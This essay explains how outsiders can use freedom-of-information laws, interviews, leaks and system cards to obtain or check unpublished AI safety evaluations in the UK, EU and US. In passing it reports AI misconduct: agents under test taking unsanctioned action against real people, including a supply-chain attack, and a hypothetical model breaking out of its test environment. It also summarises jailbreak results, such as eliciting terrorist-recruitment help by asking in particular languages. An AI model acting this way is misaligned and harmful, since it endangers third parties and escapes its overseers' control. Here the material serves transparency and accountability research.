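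Section 24 leaves more room for disclosure. In a 2025 case about social media, not UK AISI, DSIT cited national security to withhold an entire report. During the ICO's investigation, DSIT released the report with redactions, which the ICO then upheld (ICO, 2025). The requester formally lost but got some or most of the report without a lawyer or judge, whereas Protect Democracy had to sue even to get an index.

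The government may have a stronger case for withholding records on foreign-relations grounds than on policy-making grounds. In a dispute over Intellectual Property Office records, the ICO accepted the office's use of section 27 (international relations) but ordered it to release some material it had withheld under section 35 (government policy). The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the requester's appeal in October 2025. UK AISI does much of its testing on American models, sometimes jointly with CAISI, so the Cabinet Office could plausibly argue that publishing a result against American wishes would damage relations. Its argument would be stronger still for a document that came from CAISI.

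The two exemptions about publication should stop applying when officials shelve a report. Section 22 applies only if the department already intended to publish when the request arrived. Section 22A is broader, since it can cover data that will never appear in the final report, but the research has to be continuing. The ICO enforces these limits. In September 2025 it rejected a claim by the Department for Work and Pensions that the department could withhold a list of its AI tools because it planned to publish them on a government transparency site (ICO, 2025). The ICO gave the department 30 days to hand over whatever wasn't already public.

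Section 41, the exemption for confidential information, protects only information that the department obtained from someone else. UK AISI has plenty of this. In 2025, it thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for giving it tools and details of safeguards that weren't public. As with Exemption 4 in the US, section 41 covers the institute's own test scores only if they would reveal something the laboratory supplied. For other scores, the Cabinet Office would have to rely on section 43 and show that disclosure would be likely to harm somebody's commercial interests.

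Access agreements are also hard to describe as information obtained from a laboratory, because both sides write them. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal considered a contract between a council-owned airport and the airline Ryanair. It held that the council hadn't "obtained" the agreed terms from Ryanair, so section 41 didn't apply. The council's commercial argument was stronger, but the public interest in disclosure outweighed it. The decision doesn't bind later tribunals, and an agreement about testing dangerous capabilities raises security questions that an airport contract doesn't. Still, the decision gives requesters a decent argument for disclosure of at least the standard clauses, such as who may see the results and whether the laboratory can block publication.

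The closest ICO decision on an AI evaluation is discouraging, even though the Act otherwise looks generous. Someone asked the Home Office for its evaluation of a pilot of AI tools for processing asylum applications. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), published in June, the ICO held that the department could withhold the evaluation under both section 35 and section 41. The tools were for the department's own use, and the evaluation fed directly into a policy that was still developing. UK AISI's results on a model already on sale are less obviously part of a policy. But the ICO was willing to treat an AI evaluation as part of policy-making, and the Cabinet Office would no doubt cite the decision.

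If UK AISI had tested the imaginary model Heron, a requester would therefore be safest asking only whether and when the institute tested it, and what its overall scores were. The Cabinet Office might refuse even to confirm the test, but that would look odd if the laboratory had already mentioned it in Heron's system card. A later request should also have a better chance, because a score that is commercially sensitive at launch is worth much less to a rival once two newer models have replaced Heron.

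### What UK AISI publishes without a request

The institute was quite secretive at first. In May 2024 it published headline results from testing publicly available models on cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy. It found, for example, that even basic jailbreaks could get past the safeguards. But according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, it declined to say which companies' models it had tested. Customers of those companies therefore couldn't tell from the results whether the models they used had weak safeguards.

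AISI also said that month that it had tested a frontier model before release and would "share more in due course". By October it said it had reported results for four models and run "several" pre-release tests. Its publication list has no separate report on a pre-release test until November, when AISI and its American counterpart published the first of their two joint reports. Later work may include the earlier findings, but readers can't identify them.

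Since then the institute has become much more willing to name models. In November 2025 it described its alignment tests on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. These tests check whether models act against their users' or developers' intentions. In 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. The institute has also published a study of cheating, which it found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

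GPT-6 Astra offers the clearest comparison with Washington. The US government reviewed the OpenAI model under the White House framework but has published no results. UK AISI also tested it before release, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On 28 September the institute published the only government findings on Astra that the public can read. In simulations, the model attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install.

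This also weakens the argument that laboratories will stop cooperating if testers publish. OpenAI, at least, gave the institute access to Astra after the institute published its results on GPT-5.5. Anthropic did withhold its later model Mythos 5.1 from British testers, but its explanation, which the institute reported in a letter published in September, was that nobody outside the United States had access to the model.

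The institute has also reported on its own failures. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents being tested had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published with a full technical report, disclosed that the agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". On 1 October the institute described changes to its security, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

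A department trying to avoid embarrassment could have tried to withhold much of this under sections 24 and 43. The disclosure is fairly strong evidence that the institute doesn't publish only flattering information. It is weaker evidence about how much else has gone wrong, because the institute decides which incidents to disclose, and an incident that affected people outside government might have become public anyway.

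Governments can also publish, for political reasons, documents that the Act would probably have let them withhold. At the end of November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. Private advice to a prime minister is close to the centre of what section 35 protects. But Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it appeared the same day that he cited it to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham was arguing for an international agreement at the time, and the letter helped his case. A prime minister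 whose policy it undermined might have been less willing to have it published.

### What is still missing in Britain

The public doesn't have a full list of the models UK AISI has tested. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October he had named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under test but hadn't identified all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

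The access agreements are voluntary, and their terms don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory may see a report in advance, ask for changes or forbid publication. This makes the institute's silence about a model hard to interpret. The institute may not have tested the model, it may have found nothing worth reporting, or the laboratory may have objected.

Some of the institute's findings also reach only a private audience. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that they feed into daily work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. The institute often publishes its findings in aggregate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The report helps show where the technology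 is going, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular product needs that product's results.

### The EU's model reports

Unlike Britain and the United States, the EU has a single office that receives detailed safety reports from most of the leading laboratories. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

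Signatories promise to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. If they send an interim version by then, the full report can follow up to 15 working days later. The report is much closer to a laboratory's internal risk assessment than to a system card. It describes the model and its behaviour, how the developer tested it for systemic risks, what the tests found and how the safeguards work. It must also justify the release, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and include any reports from outside evaluators.

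The AI Office gets the report with no redactions except those that national security law requires. That exception could matter for American models. If the NSA classified Heron's score on its cyber benchmark, the laboratory would presumably have to leave the score out of the copy it sent to Brussels.

Signatories promise the public much less. They publish a summary of a model report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. Anyone who wants the full report has to ask the Commission for it under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access law.

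The Regulation covers documents that an EU institution has received or written, so a model report falls within it. But Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of what it obtains under the Act, and in particular to protect trade secrets, investigations and security. This confidentiality must be "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the Regulation, so Article 78 isn't a blanket ban on disclosure. It doesn't specify which should prevail in a conflict, so the Commission has to read the two together.

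### Asking Brussels for Heron's report

Suppose Heron's developer has signed the Code and Heron has just gone on sale in Europe. A researcher in Lisbon asks the Commission for Heron's Safety and Security Model Report, and she doesn't have to give a reason. The Commission registers the request and then has 15 working days to answer, plus another 15 in exceptional cases, such as a request for a very long document.

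The Commission would then normally ask the laboratory for its views. The laboratory can object but has no veto, though it could ask the EU's General Court to block a decision to release the report. The Commission could refuse access on grounds of public security, which would probably cover the details of dangerous tests and jailbreaks. That exception is absolute, so no public interest in disclosure can override it. The Commission could also refuse access to protect commercial interests or investigations, but an "overriding public interest" in disclosure overrides those exceptions, at least in theory.

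The outcome would depend largely on whether the Commission had to examine the report line by line. EU courts let it presume that whole categories of document are confidential and refuse them without examining each one. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company requested papers from the investigation of a cartel that it believed had overcharged it. The Court of Justice accepted such a presumption for the entire file. The Commission could argue that Article 78 justifies the same treatment for model reports.

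The researcher's best answer would be *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020). PTC, a drug company, had given the agency a clinical study report on a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, and another company asked to see it. The agency decided to release it with some redactions. The Court of Justice upheld that decision, ruling that the agency didn't have to presume confidentiality and that PTC had to show specifically how releasing particular passages would harm it. Like a model report, a clinical study report is a developer's evidence that its product is safe enough to sell. The comparison is imperfect because the medicines agency wanted to publish and the Commission may not. But a model report submitted routinely is also quite different from a cartel investigation file.

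Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, asked an EU research agency for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to develop an AI system that would judge from travellers' faces whether they were lying. The documents included assessments of the project's ethics and legality. The agency refused most of the request to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved. In 2021 the General Court annulled part of the refusal because general discussion of the ethics and law of such technology wasn't a company secret. It let the agency withhold the assessments of the system itself, and the Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. In Heron's case, the same approach would release the generic passages but withhold the ones people most want to read.

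Applicants find it hard to prove an overriding public interest, because the courts expect more than a general appeal to transparency. EU law does, however, presume such an interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment. In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), four members of the European Parliament relied on this presumption to overturn a refusal to release unpublished industry studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. No such presumption exists for information about the dangers of AI models.

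The Commission would therefore most likely refuse to release Heron's report at first, or release a version that adds little to the laboratory's own summary. The researcher could then ask the Commission to reconsider by making a "confirmatory application" under the Regulation. If it refused again, she could go to the General Court, which can annul the decision but would leave the Commission to make a new one. Or she could complain for free to the European Ombudsman, who can inspect the report and recommend its release but can't order it.

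It would be sensible for her to make some easier requests too. She could ask for the report's date, title page and table of contents, and for the Commission's correspondence with the laboratory about late or incomplete sections. She could also ask for any existing list of the model reports the AI Office has received, though the Commission doesn't have to create one for her. The Regulation also covers ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, according to The Next Web. ENISA's findings would be its own work rather than a company's submission, which makes them harder to withhold on commercial grounds alone.

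The table compares the three laws as they would apply to an AI safety review.

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Regulation 1049/2001 | FOIA |
| Who may ask | Anyone, anywhere | EU citizens, residents and EU-registered organisations; the Commission has also accepted requests from others | Almost anyone, anywhere |
| Deadline | 20 working days, with a reasonable extension to weigh the public interest | 15 working days, plus 15 in exceptional cases | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances |
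| Main grounds for refusal | Security bodies, national security, international relations, policy-making, confidence, commercial interests, cost | Public security, commercial interests, investigations, unfinished decisions | Classification, other statutes, confidential commercial information, internal deliberation |
| Public-interest test | Yes for most grounds, but not for security bodies | Yes for commercial interests, investigations and decision-making, but not for public security | No general test; agencies must usually foresee harm from disclosure |
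| Appeal | Internal review, then the ICO, then the First-tier Tribunal | Confirmatory application, then the General Court or the Ombudsman | Appeal within the agency, then a federal court |

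## What can interviews and leaks establish?

When an agency refuses to release a report, the people who wrote it can still talk about it, and some may have kept a copy. Interviews and leaks have supplied much of what the public knows about unpublished reviews, including the June 2026 instruction to CAISI. They are fairly good evidence that something happened, but much weaker evidence of why. An unpublished report on an exercise linked to NIST illustrates both points.

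### The NIST report and its 139 attacks

In October 2024 a group of researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI, organised the exercise, reportedly with NIST. In August 2025 WIRED revealed that the resulting report had never been published. There still doesn't seem to be a public copy.

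The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's story. About 40 researchers took part in the study and found 139 new ways to get around AI systems' safeguards. The systems they attacked included Meta's language model Llama, a Synthesia tool for making avatars, Anote's AI modelling platform, and a security product made by Robust Intelligence, now owned by Cisco. Testers could get Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They got other systems to reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also tried out AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI that NIST wrote under an executive order from President Biden, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use.

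Some of the organisers have described the exercise under their own names in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They confirm the conference, the dates and the plan to test NIST's guide along with the systems. They describe two teams of testers, six categories of risk and four companies or other "model owners" that had applied to take part. The kinds of system they mention include text-to-video, which fits Synthesia. They chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round. This doesn't obviously match The Decoder's figure of 40, though that number may include other people in the room. They give no results and attribute the government's part to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

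In *Red Teaming*, a short post on a Williams College website, a participant described "the NIST-ARIA red-teaming exercise" while the online round was still running, and mentioned the coming session at CAMLIS. ARIA is NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The post is useful evidence because the participant had no reason yet to expect a controversy. It directly links NIST only to the online round, which makes NIST's involvement at CAMLIS very likely but doesn't prove it. In *unofficial publication* (2025), written about a year later, the same participant says that "the report we wrote" about the vulnerabilities never came out.

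The figure of 139 has weaker support. It comes from WIRED's reporting, and nobody has publicly explained what counted as a new method or who checked the claims. People often disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. In November 2025 NIST did publish a report on its ARIA pilot, which included the online round. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of seven applications from five organisations. It includes a set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of them the annotators couldn't tell.

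### Why did the report never come out?

According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings were held back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The Decoder doesn't give these people's jobs, so readers can't tell whether they took part in the decision or heard about it later.

The participant from Williams connects the report's fate with January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. If officials shelved the report before Trump took office on January 20, they were working for President Biden and anticipating trouble, and Trump's staff need not have asked them to shelve it. The Decoder attributes the decision to "political pressure" in its headline, a stronger claim than its account of WIRED's sources supports. A former NIST employee told WIRED that it had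 been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under Biden.

One anonymous participant suspected that officials suppressed the report because of political resistance to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). This fits the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for NIST to remove DEI, misinformation and climate change from its risk framework. But the plan appeared six months later and also called for the kind of red teaming the participants had done. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction.

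NIST's later publications suggest that it could publish at least some red teaming under Trump. Its instructions to testers in the ARIA pilot even mention "harmful bias". CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest that the centre ran with partners including Gray Swan. The pilot was much easier to publish, though. Its testers tried to make applications reveal television plots, ignore people's diets or invent travel facts, as stand-ins for more sensitive failures, and NIST called its example applications A, B and C. Officials in any administration might hesitate to publish a report on how a well-known company's model could help people join terrorist groups.

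There are also more ordinary explanations, though no known source has confirmed them. Officials may have worried about publishing working exploits. A company may have objected. NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* lists an agreement with participants on how to handle software, access credentials and AI-generated data, and the CAMLIS exercise may have had similar terms. Trump also revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, which removed the original mandate for the guide that NIST's report covered. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

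The table shows how far the evidence goes for each claim.

| Claim | Main evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise took place | The organisers' paper and a participant's post from the time | "Researchers tested AI systems at CAMLIS in October 2024" |
| NIST was the government partner | WIRED's reporting and a participant's post about the online round | "NIST was very likely the government partner" |
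| Participants wrote a report that never came out | A participant's own account and WIRED's reporting | "Participants wrote a report, but NIST apparently never published it" |
| They found 139 new methods | WIRED's reporting | "WIRED reported that they had found 139 new methods" |
| Officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration | Several anonymous people in undisclosed roles | "Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that..." |
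| Officials objected to DEI | One participant's suspicion | "One participant suspected..., but has given no public evidence" |

### Choosing people to interview

A researcher who wanted to settle the question should choose interviewees by role. The testers know what they found but may not know why the report stalled, so interviewing more of them wouldn't make up for missing the official who had to approve publication. That official probably knows the reason, but also has the most to lose by disclosing it. Whoever compiled the report should know when it was finished and who received it, and the companies' representatives could say whether they objected.

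Most researchers find interviewees through contacts. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes this process in unusual detail. The team interviewed 26 people about red teaming between August 2023 and May 2024. They started with their own networks and asked those contacts to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. They offered a $25 gift card for each half-hour and interviewed some people twice. Different team members coded the transcripts in two rounds, so that no interview depended on one person's reading.

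The 26 interviewees were not a statistically representative sample, and were not meant to be. Nine were industry practitioners, while four had any government role listed, and one of those four was listed under government alone. The interviews can show what kinds of disagreement exist among people who test AI systems, but not what share of testers hold a view. They also ended too early to cover CAMLIS or anything in 2026.

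Snowball sampling, in which interviewees recommend other interviewees, is riskier when the goal is to establish a fact. People tend to recommend colleagues they get on with, and those colleagues have often already discussed what happened. Five interviewees may give the same account because one of them told the other four. Researchers can reduce this risk by starting with several unconnected people, such as a tester, a company employee and a congressional aide, and recording who recommended whom.

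Interviewers should also report how many people in each role they approached, and how many declined or never replied. Singh and colleagues don't say how many people turned them down. If twelve testers agree to talk about a shelved report and all three officials who handled it refuse, the resulting account will describe the testers' disappointment in detail but leave out the officials' side.

Interviewers can also ask about matters less sensitive than test results. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws partly on interviews, found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the type of access they had. An evaluator who can't discuss what a model did may still be free to say how long she had access to it and whether its safeguards were on.

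### Terms, memory and motives

"On the record" normally means the interviewer can quote the speaker by name. "On background" usually means the interviewer can use what the speaker says but must describe them in an agreed way, such as "a former CAISI official". "Off the record" should mean the interviewer won't publish what the speaker says, but many people use the term when they mean "on background". It is safer to agree in ordinary words, before the conversation starts, on what the interviewer can publish and how to describe the speaker.

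Laboratory staff and private evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements, which still bind them when they speak anonymously, and a company that identifies the speaker can sue. An interviewer should ask what an agreement covers before asking about anything it may restrict. The agreement may also be worth asking about because it can explain why an evaluator has been silent about a model.

Interviews also rely on memory, and WIRED's story appeared ten months after the exercise. A tester will probably remember a striking jailbreak for years, but is much less likely to remember how many the group found or which week a draft went to NIST. After a news story comes out, people may also repeat its figures as if they had known them all along. An interviewer can ask for something written at the time, such as a message or a calendar entry. The Williams post is more reliable on dates for this reason.

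Most people who agree to talk want something. Kennedy and colleagues want governments to adopt public red teaming, so they have an interest in showing that the CAMLIS exercise was productive. A former official may resent the people who pushed him out, and a current one may want another office to take the blame. Their accounts may still be true. But a tester who says that most of the 139 methods were trivial would be more persuasive than a company spokesman who said the same, because the tester has less reason to say it.

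### Three people, two sources

Suppose three people tell a journalist that CAISI's testers got Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, to break out of its test environment. Ana ran the test. Ben, a Commerce Department official, and Carla, who works at the laboratory, heard about it at the same briefing in March.

The journalist has three interviews but at most two independent sources: Ana's own knowledge and whatever the briefing was based on. Ben's and Carla's accounts are good evidence of what the speaker at the briefing said, especially if their notes match, but they can't independently confirm that it was true, because any mistake the speaker made would appear in both.

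Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say the journalist starts out thinking the odds are four to one against the story, and that an independent source is four times as likely to report the breakout if it happened as if it didn't. Each such source multiplies the odds by four. Three would make the odds sixteen to one in favour, or about 94%. Two make them four to one, or 80%. If it turns out that Ana gave the briefing, there is really only one source, and the odds are even. (Ben and Carla are worth slightly more than a single listener, because they are unlikely to have misheard in the same way.)

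The journalist can check whether her sources are independent by asking each person how they know, and then who told their source. If the briefer relied on a separate review of the logs, the journalist could write that two people with separate knowledge of the tests described the breakout. If she has only Ben's and Carla's accounts, she should write that officials discussed a breakout at a briefing. In either case, she should not write that three sources confirmed it.

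The NIST story has the same problem. WIRED's anonymous sources may include the Williams participant or some of Kennedy's co-authors, so treating the blog post and the paper as separate confirmation of WIRED's story could mean counting the same people twice. The organisers' paper and NIST's 2024 plan for the ARIA pilot aren't fully independent either, because Reva Schwartz and Rumman Chowdhury helped write both.

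### Checking a leaked document

A leaked document avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to remember what it contained. But it may be a forgery, a superseded draft or one page of a longer argument. If someone sends a researcher what looks like the missing NIST report, it could be any of these.

Someone who receives a leaked review should first find out how the sender got it and whether a person in the sender's role would have had it. She can then compare the contents with what Kennedy and colleagues have published: four model owners, two teams and six categories of risk. A match is only weak support, because a forger could have read the same paper. Details that aren't public are better evidence, if a tester can confirm them without seeing the document. Mistakes about dates are often more revealing. If the review is dated January 2025 but calls the US centre "CAISI", someone wrote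 or edited it later, because the centre didn't yet have that name.

File metadata, such as the author's name and the date of creation, is worth checking but easy to change. Emails can offer stronger evidence, because many mail servers add a DKIM signature, a cryptographic signature computed from the text and some of the headers, to outgoing messages. Anyone with the complete original message and the server's public key can check whether the signed parts have changed since the server sent them. A screenshot or a forwarded copy usually can't be checked this way. A valid signature proves only that the message is genuine, and its writer may still have been mistaken or lying.

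The best way to check a leaked report is often to get a second copy from someone who doesn't know the first source. The researcher can also ask the agency about the report, but "no comment" isn't a confirmation. If she establishes that the report is real, she still has to ask whether it is the final version and why the first source wanted her to have it.

An episode at OpenAI illustrates what documents can establish. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers over equity. The signature showed that he had approved the documents, but not whether he had read the clause.

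### Protecting the people who talk

Journalists have exposed sources while trying to authenticate documents. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent The Intercept a classified report on Russian hacking. The Intercept gave the government a copy to check. Investigators saw creases suggesting someone had printed it, found that only six people had done so, and discovered that one of them, Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

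Laboratories and security agencies log who opens which file, so a source who first opened a report the day before a story appeared will be easy to find. It is safer for sources to avoid work devices altogether, even to look up a reporter's address. It is also safer to describe a document to an agency than to send it, and to publish retyped extracts instead of an image of the page. Even retyped extracts can identify a copy if the agency gave each reader a slightly different version.

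Descriptions can also identify people. Singh and colleagues gave most interviewees pseudonyms and hid their employers, but printed each person's sector, a short description of their role and the exact date of the interview. A colleague with access to a shared calendar might work out who an interviewee was. The month or quarter would have been enough for most readers. The risk is greater for a centre as small as CAISI, where "a former official who worked on biological testing" might describe only two people.

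Interviewers also shouldn't promise more secrecy than they can provide. Researchers at Boston College told former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups that their interviews would stay secret until they died, but US courts made the college hand over some of the recordings for a police investigation. Approval from an ethics board doesn't protect interviews from a subpoena. The most reliable protection is to destroy names, recordings and contact lists as soon as they are no longer needed.

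### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people from retaliation by their employers. They cover only certain kinds of wrongdoing, and often only reports to certain recipients, so a person who would be protected for writing to a regulator may not be protected for sending the same letter to a newspaper.

| Who is speaking | Main law | Protected recipients | Is the press included? |
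|---|---|---|---|
| Most US federal employees, including CAISI's | Whistleblower Protection Act | Almost anyone, if the information isn't classified or barred by statute; otherwise mainly inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel and Congress | Yes, for information that isn't classified or barred by statute |
| Employees of US government contractors and grantees | Title 41, section 4712 of the US Code | Congress, inspectors general, agency officials, courts and certain managers | No |
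| Staff who manage serious risks at frontier laboratories in California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company | No |
| UK workers, including UK AISI's | Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | The employer, certain regulators and, under stricter conditions, others | Sometimes, but not if the disclosure is a crime |
| Workers reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act | Directive 2019/1937 | The employer and the authorities | Yes, if the authorities fail to act or the danger is urgent |

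To be protected as a whistleblower, a US federal employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress made clear that this can include the censorship of research or technical information. Shelving a safety report is similar, but the employee would still have to connect the censorship to one of the listed wrongs. Shelving a report that described an imminent danger would probably qualify, but shelving one out of caution might not.

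An agency can't remove this protection just by writing a secrecy rule. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some overnight flights to save on hotel costs. Agency regulations barred the disclosure, but the Supreme Court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act still protected him, because only a ban in a statute could have removed that protection. A CAISI employee who revealed a laboratory's trade secrets would be in a weaker position because a statute forbids federal employees to disclose them.

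Laboratory staff have narrower rights. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety incidents when they report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who thinks a system card misleads customers about a lesser danger may have to rely on other laws. Since 2016, a federal statute has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

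Someone with a document to leak should therefore talk to a lawyer before talking to a reporter. An interviewer can say so at the start, though she may lose the interview as a result.

### Using interviews and records together

Interviews and freedom-of-information requests make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Interviewees can explain why officials made a decision, even one made by telephone and never written down, and can say which records exist. Records are better evidence of what officials wrote and when, and unlike an interviewee's account, they don't change after a news story.

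The journalist Todd Feathers asked NIST for the minutes and agendas of its AI safety consortium (*AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*). An agenda can show that members were due to discuss red teaming on a certain day, but somebody who attended could say how long the discussion lasted and whether it was serious.

The same approach might settle part of the NIST case. A participant could supply the report's title, the date of the last draft and the name of the official who received it, and a requester could then ask for the emails about publishing it. The political explanation would look weaker if those emails showed a company's lawyers objecting in early January, and much stronger if they showed an official advising colleagues to wait for the inauguration. NIST might well withhold the advice but release the names and dates, which would at least show which administration was in office when the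 work stopped.

The requester has to be careful about how much of the interview to include in the request. If only four people know the draft's exact title and the request quotes it, NIST could infer that one of them spoke to the interviewer. A request for "all reports on the October 2024 exercise at CAMLIS" should produce the same document without exposing the source.

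## How can outsiders check an assessment they are not allowed to read?

Outsiders can check a good deal about a review they can't read, although each method covers only part of it. Laboratories publish some of what testers found. Reviewers with private access can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but the laboratory usually has some control over what they publish. Once a model is on sale, anyone can rerun some of the tests. Cryptography can rule out a few kinds of cheating, such as rewriting a report later.

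### What system cards report about outside testing

AI companies have sometimes described government findings in detail. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published blog posts about their work with CAISI and UK AISI, which CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarises. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in its systems. Its engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's AI agent about half the time. Anthropic described a jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. NIST referred readers to the two companies' posts.

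System cards in 2026 have been less informative. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, reported too late, or asked the companies not to mention its work. Readers can't tell from the cards which explanation is right.

Private evaluators are easier to check because they often publish their own accounts. METR put summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on its website, so readers can compare them with the laboratories' accounts. When CAISI tests an American model, usually only the laboratory publishes an account.

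The 2025 posts from both companies were also biased toward weaknesses that had led to improvements, and the same bias is worth looking for in any system card. Those examples are useful, but a reader would also want to know how long the testers had, how many attacks failed, and which weaknesses remained when the model went on sale.

Comparing two documents from the same company can reveal more than reading either alone. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on a staff survey, in which none of 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to the system card, three participants had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that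 the follow-up may have put pressure on them, a concern that anyone reading both documents could have raised.

Other errors are invisible from outside. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than the system card reported. The mistake made the model look more dangerous, so it is unlikely to have been spin, but readers of the card could not have found it.

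Anthropic's risk reports also cover things that system cards may not, including models it hasn't released. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off in the contractor chats for about eleven months. Customers could hardly have discovered this by testing the product.

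### What state laws make laboratories disclose

California's SB 53 makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Its main requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can include all of this. The company must also publish the safety framework it follows.

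Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, comes from a company large enough for SB 53 to cover. The company must provide only a summary of its tests on release day, and it can keep the internal risk report private. SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit.

Companies file some other material confidentially. They send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's public-records law exempts both from disclosure. If the laboratory's staff were already using Heron's unreleased successor, the state might hold a summary of the risks, but the public couldn't get it through a records request.

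Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This somewhat resembles a Vaughn index, in which a government agency justifies to a court what it has withheld from a records request, but here a company writes the justifications and no judge is assigned to review them.

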